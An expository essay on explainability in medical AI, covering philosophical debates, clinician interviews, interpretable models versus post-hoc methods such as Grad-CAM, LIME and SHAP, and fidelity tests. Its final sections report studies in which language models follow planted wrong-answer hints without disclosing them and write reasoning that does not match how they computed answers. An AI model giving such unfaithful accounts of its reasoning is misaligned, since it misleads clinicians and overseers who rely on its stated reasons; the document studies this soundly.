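Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts from the opposite claim. An explanation in the philosophers' sense has to be true, and he thinks nobody can find the true causes of a black box's decisions, partly because training involves randomness. This seems too strong for a network whose parameters no longer change. Anyone with the parameters can recalculate a score and get the same answer every time, so a true account of the calculation exists. More importantly for a clinic, Páez agrees with Erasmus and colleagues that a complete account of the calculation would not help a person understand the decision.

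Páez concludes that developers should aim for understanding and use whatever produces it in the intended user. Family doctors aren't expected to become computer scientists, so an explanation that works for the engineer who wrote it may be useless in a clinic. The doctor may also have only a minute to read it. Páez notes that none of the methods in one large survey came with real experiments on how long people take to understand the result.

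He also argues that an account can produce understanding without being literally true. An underground map shows the wrong distances and tunnel routes, yet passengers understand the network better from it than from an accurate plan. It must still show the right lines, stations and interchanges. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" and says a good one is "true enough" for its purpose. The underground map is true enough for changing trains but not for digging a new tunnel. An engineer can also use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false.

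Understanding also takes more than knowing a correct fact. Páez imagines someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. A doctor who reads "haemorrhages raised this score" is in a similar position if she can't say whether a sharper photograph would have changed the result. Páez infers that nobody can understand a single output without understanding something about the model as a whole.

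A false account may produce only a feeling of understanding. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a man believes that vandals burned down his house, but the cause was faulty wiring. His explanation may satisfy him, but he doesn't understand why his house burned down. Mattioli and Pelillo warn that plausible but inaccurate explanations of medical AI can create misplaced confidence in the same way. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice leads people to trust a system more than they should. Páez himself admits that simplified models can give "false assurances of comprehensibility".

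This objection shows that we can't judge an explanation by whether it satisfies the user, but it doesn't show that every simplification is a mistake. The map is wrong about distances, which passengers can ignore, while the man is wrong about what he wants to know. Páez requires a simplified model to be easy to follow, match the original closely and come with a clear statement of its limits.

A hospital could also test whether users understand the program. Suppose the maker of a retinal program tells clinicians that the program refers patients when it finds haemorrhages, but its score also depends on the make of camera. The hospital could show an ophthalmologist 20 new photographs from two kinds of camera and ask her to predict the program's results. If she is often wrong about photographs from one of the cameras, the explanation has not helped her understand the program well enough, however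 sensible it sounded.

### Four things to understand

"Understanding the AI" can refer to at least four things:

- *How the model works*: what data the developers used, what the parts of the model do and how they combine.
- *Why it gave this output*: what in this patient's photograph or record made the difference.
- *When it fails*: for which patients, equipment and settings its results are less reliable.
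- *The disease itself*: what causes it, how it progresses and what treatment can do.

A person can understand any of these while knowing little about the others. Doctors understood a great deal about diabetic retinopathy before anyone built a program to detect it. An engineer can know every step of a network's training and not know that the network fails on patients with cataracts, if nobody has tested it on them.

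The reason for an output is especially easy to mistake for a fact about the disease. Lim and colleagues mention a program that might use hair colour to predict an outcome. Hair colour would then explain the prediction, but dyeing a patient's hair would not improve her health. Even a medically sensible reason can mislead. A haemorrhage may explain a high retinal score, but it results from the damage diabetes has done to the blood vessels. Mattioli and Pelillo cite Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's view that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of both a statistical association and a mechanism. A list of the features that influenced a program's output is not enough to establish either.

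Knowing when a program fails includes knowing why it might be uncertain. Bakumenko and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from the data, such as a noisy measurement or a difficult case, from uncertainty that comes from the model, perhaps because its training data included too few similar patients. When a program reads retinal photographs, the type of uncertainty affects what should happen next. A nurse can retake a blurred photograph, but if the patient has a rare eye condition that wasn't in the training data, a second photograph won't help and the patient needs to see an eye doctor.

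### One result, four people

Suppose a retinal program scores a photograph of a 47-year-old man with diabetes at 0.83. The threshold is 0.5, so the screen shows "refer". What each person needs to understand depends on the decision they must make.

| Who | Decision | Most needs to understand | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the program needs correcting | How the model works, why it gave this output and when it fails | Detailed knowledge of treatment |
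| Family doctor | Whether to act on the result, and how urgently | When the program fails, and the disease | How the model works |
| Patient | Whether to go to the eye clinic | The disease, and how often a "refer" result is wrong | How the model works |
| Regulator | Whether clinics may go on using the program | When it fails, and how the developers built and tested it | Why it gave this output, unless it fits a pattern of complaints |

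The developer might cover different parts of the photograph and see when the score drops. If it drops when she covers a reflection from the camera lens, the program has a fault, even if this patient has retinopathy. She would need an ophthalmologist to tell her which marks in the photograph are signs of disease.

The family doctor can't grade the photograph, so she could check little of what a heatmap showed her. She can check whether the man has cataracts, already has an eye diagnosis or has noticed any change in his sight. A reason for the output is more useful to the specialist who sees him next, because she can look for the haemorrhage herself. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) makes similar distinctions. The doctor performing an endoscopy may need to know where the suspicious tissue is, while a pathologist may need evidence she can trace to the shapes of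 cells.

According to that review, a patient needs to know in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. The man with diabetes might want to hear that high blood sugar can damage the retina before he notices anything, that treatment works best early, and that about half of the people with a "refer" result at clinics like this one turn out not to need a referral. Mattioli and Pelillo also distinguish the causal detail physicians use to justify a treatment from the everyday account that helps patients connect their symptoms to a cause.

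The regulator needs to see many results at once, because it can learn almost nothing from one correct referral about whether the program misses disease in older patients or whether a clinic is using the version the company tested.

These are starting points rather than fixed roles. If the man asks why the program referred him, he is asking for the reason behind its output, and "the computer flagged it" doesn't give him that reason.

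### What clinicians ask for

Recent interviews suggest that clinicians want explanations less consistently than much of the literature assumes. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The clinicians valued explanations that were clear, plausible and useful for deciding what to do, particularly in complex or unfamiliar cases. Some thought junior staff needed them more.

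The interviewers also showed the participants a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient may deteriorate. Two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same warning. For one patient, one method listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm as the main factor, and the other left it out. The clinicians were not greatly concerned, as long as the warning was accurate. They may have treated the warning as a prompt to examine the patient, which intensive care staff can do at once. But the researchers deliberately chose cases in which the warnings were correct, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would use conflicting reasons to spot a wrong warning.

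Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first use a tool and less as they become familiar with it. This is plausible, but none of the participants reported having used AI-driven decision support, so the conclusion is mostly a prediction.

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025). Most did not need to know how an AI system reached its reading of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One emergency doctor, who felt overwhelmed with information, said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less." A few wanted explanations, partly to learn about a program's weaknesses.

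This finding depends on a strict definition of explainability, which the researchers took to mean the ability to comprehend every step by which an algorithm produces an output. A clinician could reasonably do without that and still want to know which part of the trace looked abnormal, and the participants did like pictures that highlighted it. The finding also depends on guaranteed accuracy, which no one can promise for a particular patient. Many of the same clinicians distrusted the automatic readings that ECG machines already print. One junior doctor said she was terrified when a machine reported a serious heart attack and she could see no sign of one. A clinician in that position needs some way to find out whether the machine is wrong.

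Other studies also found more demand for explanations of particular cases than of the model. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025) examined 16 articles on what health professionals want explained. Fourteen stressed explanations of the output, four discussed explanations of the model, and only three discussed how developers prepare the data. If clinicians don't want to study data preparation, the hospital has to find someone who will, because a program can learn to recognise a camera instead of a disease when the two are correlated in the data.

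In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), nine of 20 British clinicians said they would have more confidence in a recommendation that came with its rationale, especially if the recommendation was unfamiliar. One family doctor, choosing an antidepressant for a patient who took aspirin, wanted to see the risk of bleeding on one drug weighed against the weight gain or higher blood pressure that another might cause. These are facts about the drugs and the patient, and a program or a good textbook could supply them without anyone understanding how the program works.

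For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians in Toronto, who saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. The clinicians wanted to know which variables had driven a prediction and what information the model lacked. They would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it did badly. They also regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, although the score gives no reason for the output and helps only if it matches how often the model is right.

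Lim and colleagues add that an explanation can do less when time is short. In an emergency, clinicians may want only information that could change their next action, and more detail may hinder them. Interviews about imagined tools show what clinicians expect to find useful, which may differ from what helps them make better decisions.

### When an update makes understanding out of date

Clinicians can come to understand a program through experience. An ophthalmologist who has compared hundreds of its grades with her own may know that it grades eyes with old laser scars too severely but can be trusted on haemorrhages. If the maker releases a new version, some of what she knows may no longer be true.

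Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for cases where experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Hatherley distinguishes it from *inference opacity*, where experts can't say why a model produces a given output from a given input, and *training opacity*, where they can't say how the training data led to the model's parameters.

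Makers have good reason to update their models, because patients, equipment and record systems change, and a model that worked well on the old data may do worse on the new. But even a small update can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. Hatherley imagines a doctor who sees two patients, alike in every relevant respect, one before an update and one after. The model gives them different diagnoses, and the doctor can't assume that the newer one is correct, because a version that is better on average may be worse for patients like these. A doctor who works at two hospitals can face the same problem if each hospital updates its copy separately on its own patients' data.

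Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted people's sense of when to rely on a program. The combined performance of person and program fell sharply, then recovered as people learned how the new version behaved. In a hospital, patients would suffer the effects of poorer decisions while staff learned.

Human advice changes too. A consultant may change her advice after reading new research, and official guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley accepts that this can also cause harm, as it did when recommendations on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a consultant can explain why she changed her mind, and a little new information is less likely to change her advice drastically.

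Ordinary explanations don't solve the problem, because they describe only the current version. A method could compare the two versions, but Hatherley expects the resulting explanations to be approximate and possibly misleading. Makers could publish an "update card" listing changes in accuracy, training data and known limits, though this may be too general to help with a particular patient.

Developers could also design updates to preserve what the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version grades 90 of 100 photographs correctly and the new one grades 92 correctly, including 84 of those 90. The compatibility score is 84/90, or about 93%. The new version is more accurate, but it makes six errors in cases where clinicians had learned they could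 rely on the program.

A family doctor who can't grade photographs has less of this experience to lose. She depends on a short list of warnings about when the program fails. An update could make that list wrong without changing anything on her screen, and so could new patients or a new camera. Before installing an update, the hospital could run a stored set of photographs through both versions, ask an ophthalmologist to examine each one whose result changed, and correct the doctor's list if the changes follow a pattern.

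## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explained black box

Running stored retinal photographs through two versions of a program shows which results changed, but not why. A hospital that wants reasons can use an interpretable model, or keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Some philosophers would do without reasons and judge the program by evidence that it is reliable.

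People can read the reasons for an interpretable model's output directly from its calculation. A post-hoc explanation of a black box only describes the calculation, and the description can be wrong. A hospital might still prefer the black box if it finds more disease, so the choice depends on how much less accurate an interpretable model would be and how faithful the explanations are.

### The pneumonia model that favoured patients with asthma

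In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate was a neural network. Another method produced readable rules from the same records, and according to one of them, asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept them alive.

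The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. It had presumably learned the same pattern, and they could have corrected it for asthma, but nobody could tell what other such patterns it had learned.

Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their new model adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

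score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

Other terms cover pairs of facts, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability of death. A doctor can look at each contribution on its own graph. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and the team could correct that term without rebuilding the rest of the model. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried.

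Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Patients with asthma did well in those records too, so the rule made the model more accurate on them. This case is the best argument for interpretable models in medicine, because it shows that a dangerous error can improve a model's measured accuracy.

The readable form was not enough by itself, however, because someone had to look at the asthma graph and recognise that it was medically implausible. For many diseases, nobody knows enough to say which patterns are implausible. The method also depends on inputs that mean something to a doctor, such as "asthma" rather than the brightness of one pixel.

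### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation can't agree with the black box in every case. If it did, it would be an interpretable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box.
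2. The explanation is therefore sometimes wrong about what the black box computed, and users can't tell when.
3. People shouldn't rest decisions about health or liberty on an account that may be wrong in this way.
4. Developers who make the effort can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
5. So people shouldn't use a black box for such decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate.

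An explanation can disagree with its model without being wrong, because it can leave things out and still be right about what it includes, just as an underground map leaves out distances. But someone has to check that the omissions don't matter. A summary of the pneumonia network that left out asthma would have looked sensible, even though that omission mattered.

Rudin describes constraints that developers can impose to make a model interpretable, rather than giving one definition. For example, they can use few variables, let each variable's effect add to the others, or allow the predicted risk only to rise as a measurement gets worse. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) defends her approach with reservations. He cites an experiment in which people struggled to notice glitches even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

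### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that using a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and that unless some other benefit makes up for this, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." Like Sagona and colleagues, he compares AI with drugs that work for unknown reasons, and he thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it.

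London assumes that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, especially for tables of meaningful values, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. She argues that small differences in accuracy between methods matter less than the ability to read a model, notice problems in the data and improve the next version. The pneumonia model supports her argument for this kind of data.

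Interpretable models are harder to use on scans. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) survey about 409 brain-imaging studies. They report that older machine-learning methods do reasonably well when experts first extract measurements from a scan, such as the volume of the hippocampus, but tend to do much worse on the raw image. Deep networks learn directly from the image. They also warn that simple models such as short decision trees may sacrifice predictive ability for transparency.

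The drawbacks of choosing an interpretable model are even greater for language models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to build language models with far fewer active connections, which makes their internal workings easier to trace. Such a model would have to be much larger than an ordinary one to perform as well, which is currently impractical.

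The choice between an interpretable model and an explained black box depends on the data. A hospital buying a sepsis score that uses twenty laboratory values has good reason to ask for an interpretable model. A clinic buying a retinal camera would probably lose some accuracy by insisting on one, and it should ask to see how both kinds of model performed on the same patients.

### Networks with a readable part

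Grote distinguishes *strong* interpretability, as in a short decision tree, from *moderate* interpretability, in which developers build a readable component into a deep network. He thinks only the moderate kind has much chance of matching the best networks on medical images.

His main example is a model by Alina Barnett, Rudin and others (2021) that assesses lumps on mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, because a lump's edge helps show whether it is cancerous. From these images, the network learned typical examples, called prototypes. Given a new mammogram, it highlights the part it is assessing, measures how closely that part resembles each prototype, and bases its estimate on the resemblance. A radiologist can compare the highlighted edge with the prototype and disagree that they are alike.

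The radiologists in the study had an AUROC of 0.91, and the model's was about 0.07 lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, so the result doesn't show how much the interpretable component lowered performance. He also doubts that building such a component into a network's last layers differs sharply from adding one on top afterwards. The similarity scores come from a deep network, and a radiologist can't follow why the network treats two edges as alike. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis likewise insist that built-in explanations still need checking.

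Another design, called BagNets, divides an image into small patches, scores each patch separately and adds the scores. A map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the total. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, BagNets came close to the best networks of the time. The design suits a disease that appears as small scattered spots, but it would work poorly if the diagnosis depended on how distant parts of the image relate.

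### Accuracy and what happens to patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that London's charge also applies to a blanket preference for accuracy. They say this preference could lead to deaths too, because patients benefit only if doctors use a model's output well.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. A black box misses 100 of them and an interpretable model misses 130. If doctors who can read the interpretable model's reasons catch 50 of its misses, while doctors using the black box catch only 10, then 80 patients go undiagnosed with the interpretable model and 90 with the black box. If doctors catch only 20 of the interpretable model's misses, 110 patients go undiagnosed with it, and the black box is better. Experiments are needed to test whether readable reasons help doctors catch enough misses to make up for the interpretable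 model's extra ones.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors may refuse to use models they can't understand. Even if this is a prejudice, they think it gives designers a reason to build interpretable models, because an accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors won't use it. This is reasonable advice to a company, but training or seeing a model perform well locally might change doctors' preferences. Patients may also have different preferences. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to prioritize explanations over accuracy in health care than in other areas.

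The two sides disagree less than the talk of lethal prejudice suggests. London opposes always preferring simple models but allows that other benefits could outweigh lost accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could do a lot of good, though they don't think accuracy should always take priority. Both positions require evidence about patient outcomes.

Grote favours interpretable models because they may perform more steadily when they move to a new hospital. Some of the most impressive networks owe part of their score to quirks of the test data, and several that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. He would rather have a model whose workings people know reasonably well than one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and can go badly wrong in others. But an interpretable model can fail at a new hospital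 too. The asthma rule, for example, would fail wherever patients with asthma don't go straight to intensive care. Because the rule is readable, though, a doctor at the new hospital could see the problem before using the model.

### How a saliency map marks an image

A hospital that keeps its black box can choose among many post-hoc explanation methods. For scans and photographs, the usual one is a heatmap, also called a *saliency map*. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel, how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

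A popular method called Grad-CAM uses the network's internal *feature maps* instead. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the network has picked up a certain pattern. The method has three steps:

1. For each feature map, calculate how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the numbers in the map rose slightly. The average over the grid is the map's weight.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
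3. Replace any negative totals with zero and lay the grid over the image as colours.

Suppose one feature map has a value of 4 in the lower left of the photograph and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 3 in the upper right and a weight of −0.2. The lower left scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and is highlighted. The upper right scores −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which is set to zero, so the heatmap doesn't show that this region counted against the diagnosis.

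The grid is also much coarser than the image. In a common type of network, an image 384 pixels wide shrinks to a grid of 12 by 12, so each square covers 32 by 32 pixels. If a small haemorrhage and a reflection from the camera lens fall in the same square, the heatmap can't show which mattered. Grote similarly notes that saliency maps show clinicians where to look without identifying what they should see there.

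Heatmaps can still expose gross errors. If the brightest area of a chest X-ray's heatmap is over a text label in the corner, the developers know something has gone wrong. A heatmap that highlights the lungs is less informative, because the model could be using the lungs in the wrong way.

Hatherley and colleagues describe another kind of explanation, which shows the user a similar earlier case. IDx-DR could display the most similar photograph on record alongside a "refer" result. An ophthalmologist might find the comparison useful, but she would have to guess which similarity the program had responded to.

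### Local surrogate models

For a table of patient data, one option is a *local surrogate*, a simple model that has to match the black box only for patients very similar to the one in question. The best-known version is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016.

A black box might estimate the risk of sepsis for a 70-year-old patient with raised lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Explanation software creates thousands of imaginary patients by varying her age, lactate and other values, and runs the black box on each. It gives each imaginary patient *z* a weight *w*(*z*), which is larger the more closely *z* resembles the real patient. Then it finds the simple model *g* that best matches the black box *f*, by minimizing the total of *w*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². The simple model is usually a weighted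 sum of a few variables, and its coefficients serve as the explanation. They might show that, for patients similar to this one, the estimated risk rises by five points for each extra unit of lactate.

The explanation depends on which imaginary patients count as similar. Suppose lactate has no effect on the black box's risk score below 4 and adds 20 points above it. For a patient with a lactate of 3, a surrogate fitted only to values between 2.5 and 3.5 would show that lactate makes no difference, while one fitted to values from 1 to 6 would show that it matters a great deal. Each describes the black box correctly over its own range, but a doctor who sees only one could be badly misled about what would happen if the patient got slightly worse.

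### Shapley values

Unlike surrogates, Shapley values guarantee that the contributions add up to the result. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them into SHAP, a method for explaining predictions.

Suppose the sepsis program uses only age and lactate. Given neither value, it estimates a patient's risk at 10%. Given only her age, it estimates 14%, and given only her lactate, 22%. Given both, it estimates 34%. The explanation has to divide the 24-point rise between age and lactate, and the division depends on which is added first.

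| Order | Points for age | Points for lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, then lactate | 14 − 10 = 4 | 34 − 14 = 20 | 24 |
| Lactate, then age | 34 − 22 = 12 | 22 − 10 = 12 | 24 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Neither order is more correct than the other, so the method takes the average. Age gets 8 points and lactate gets 16.

Age alone adds 4 points and lactate alone adds 12, for a total of 16. The other 8 points arise only when the patient is old and also has high lactate, and the method splits them equally between age and lactate. The final figures don't show this split, so a doctor who reads "age: 8 points" can't tell that age would add only 4 points if the program had no lactate value for the patient.

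With two facts there are four combinations to evaluate, but with 20 there are more than a million, so the software usually estimates the Shapley values. Most models also need a value for every input, so a prediction based only on her age still needs something in place of her lactate. A common solution is to fill in lactate values from other patients and average the resulting predictions. If those patients come from intensive care instead of a general ward, the baseline and the Shapley values change, even though the patient and the model are the same.

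### What contributions don't show about causes

As with hair colour in Lim and colleagues' example, the 16 points for lactate explain the program's estimate but don't show what causes the patient's risk. A drug that cleared lactate from her blood without treating the infection might not help her.

An accurate Shapley explanation of the neural network trained on the pneumonia records might have given asthma a negative value, meaning that asthma reduced the predicted risk. That would have been true of the network, but a doctor who took it as a fact about the disease might have sent patients with asthma home. A doctor who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could have used the same explanation to find the fault, provided they saw explanations for enough patients to notice the pattern. This suggests that post-hoc methods can do some of what Rudin wants from interpretable models.

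*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adds that LIME and SHAP show which features influenced a prediction but not what associations the model has learned. Hatherley and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining a judgement and justifying it. "Lactate added 16 points" explains the estimate, but justifying it would require evidence that patients with these values develop sepsis about 34% of the time.

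### Scrambling the model to test the explanation

An explanation can look sensible but lack *fidelity*, meaning that it doesn't accurately describe what the model did. Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a test for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They made a heatmap for a trained network, then replaced the network's parameters with random numbers and made another for the same image. The randomised network has learned nothing, so a heatmap that depends on learning should look very different. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

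The heatmaps often hardly changed. If a method highlights the blood vessels in a retinal photograph whether or not the network has learned anything, its heatmap reflects the photograph rather than the network. Grote reports that Nishanth Arun and colleagues repeated the research with medical images in 2021.

The test can only rule methods out, because a heatmap that changes when the parameters do may still mark the wrong places.

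### Comparing heatmaps with experts' markings

Many developers check heatmaps against areas outlined by doctors, assuming that a good heatmap falls on the tumour. But while doctors can mark where the tumour is, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that they can't mark what evidence the model used. If the model relies on something outside the tumour, a faithful heatmap will highlight that instead, so a heatmap that falls neatly on the tumour will be misleading.

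Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether explanations that agree better with doctors also have better fidelity. They used 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained two networks to tell three types of tumour apart, one of them in the ordinary way. The other's training also rewarded consistent heatmaps, so that flipping an image, for example, would flip its heatmap too.

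The brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour for 27% of images with the ordinary network and 36% with the other network. The researchers measured fidelity by removing or restoring parts of each image in the order the heatmap ranked them and recording how the network's confidence changed.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent heatmaps | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
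| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27% | 36% | Higher |
| Confidence while restoring the top-ranked pixels | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Confidence while deleting the top-ranked pixels | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Score for removing whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

One measure of fidelity improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. These results show that a company can't prove its heatmaps are faithful by pointing out that they fall on tumours. The differences are small and come from a single collection of images, so they don't show that the special training damaged fidelity.

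Both networks identified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The heatmaps may have been inaccurate, or they may have correctly shown that the networks were using the wrong evidence. The second explanation is possible because earlier research had found that a model can identify the type of tumour in this collection from other parts of the image, including clues from how someone chose the slices. Akter and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct, and comparing the heatmaps with more tumour outlines wouldn't settle it either.

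### Removing parts of the image

Deleting the highlighted area tests fidelity more directly, because the model's confidence should fall if it was using that area. But it is hard to choose what to put in its place. A black square on a breast scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may collapse even if it was not using the deleted area.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The researchers deleted areas of each scan in several ways, including blacking them out and making the network skip them. For comparison, they also deleted areas in random order. The figures below give the network's average confidence during deletion, so a lower number suggests a more faithful heatmap.

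| Order of deletion | Blacking areas out | Making the network skip them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When black squares covered the deleted areas, the heatmaps looked hardly better than random guesses, and HiResCAM, which was designed to be more faithful than Grad-CAM, did no better than chance. When the network skipped those areas instead, all three methods clearly beat the random order. A company could therefore make its heatmaps look useless or respectable by choosing how to delete image areas.

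Poolpol and colleagues prefer skipping because it leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. Their network was right only 57% of the time. They reply, correctly, that a heatmap should describe a model faithfully however accurate the model is, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network. A hospital should therefore ask for fidelity tests on the program it is buying, and ask how the company removed parts of the image.

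### When a language model writes its own reasons

Large language models can give reasons without a separate explanation method. Many write out reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a doctor asks whether a patient should take a blood thinner, the model might write a paragraph weighing the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding and recommending a drug.

The written steps can affect the answer, because the model generates each new word from all the words before it. But the model can also reach the answer through internal calculations that never appear in the text. Barez and colleagues recount an example in which researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined several simultaneous calculations, one of which resembled looking up the rough sum of two numbers of about that size. When the model was asked how it got the answer,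 its response described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps helped produce the answer and it includes every important factor. They doubt that current models can meet this standard consistently, because a model does many calculations in parallel and a text can present only one line of argument. They analyzed 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and about 22% had central claims that depended on the text faithfully describing the model's computation. Among the medical papers, the share was 40% (14 of 35).

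Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the model's answer. In one such test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that these tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. An explanation that leaves out the hint might still describe the other steps accurately.

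### Tests on medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. They had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of their reasoning. When the researchers blanked out those words and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

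This evidence is weaker than it looks, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor who lost one would often give the same answer. To show that a step played no part in the answer, a study would have to remove all the clues that could stand in for it.

The hints gave clearer results. When the researchers added a line saying a wrong option was correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. A doctor reading the explanations from those two would have found medical arguments for the wrong answer and no mention of the hint. In a clinic, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might act as such a hint. Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others, so its greater openness didn't make it more accurate. Placing the correct answer in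 the same position in every example had little effect on the models, although it had misled older ones.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of 14 language models on four sets of medical questions. The researchers changed clinically important details, such as replacing "acute" with "chronic" or swapping the patient's sex. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed the question to chronic mountain sickness, the model gave the same answer, and its written reasoning still discussed the acute form.

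Across the 11 models whose reasoning was available to read, the reasoning text did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such cases. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. But a doctor should still worry that the text left out a detail she would want the model to consider.

The text may still have described the computation accurately. A model that wrote about acute sickness, for example, may have computed its answer without using the word "chronic". The figure is also a poor guide to quality, since the model with the lowest rate, Meditron-7B, answered only 24% of questions correctly.

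Two other results from Xu and colleagues bear more directly on faithfulness. The models stayed about as accurate when the researchers damaged their written steps, and when they asked for an answer with no steps at all. The models evidently didn't need the reasoning they displayed for these questions. They still had the original question when the steps were damaged, so they may have solved it again. The 11 models are also fairly small, and a larger model working on a complicated case might depend on its written steps much more. Barez and colleagues expect chains of thought to be more faithful on hard problems than on easy ones.

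### Why written reasoning may encourage deference

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" can lead people to hand their judgement over to a machine, because they make a program look like something that thinks. Seeming to think isn't enough to make people defer to it, since they don't let just any thinking person calculate a drug dose. But many people also believe that computers are objective and that AI knows more than they do, so a program that seems to reason can look like an expert whose judgement should replace their own.

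The paper makes a conceptual argument, with no new experiment. It doesn't claim that written reasoning always increases deference, and how clinicians respond to explanations is an empirical question. But it identifies a risk that fidelity tests would miss. A perfectly faithful explanation can still explain a wrong answer, and a reader who takes the model for an expert may accept both.

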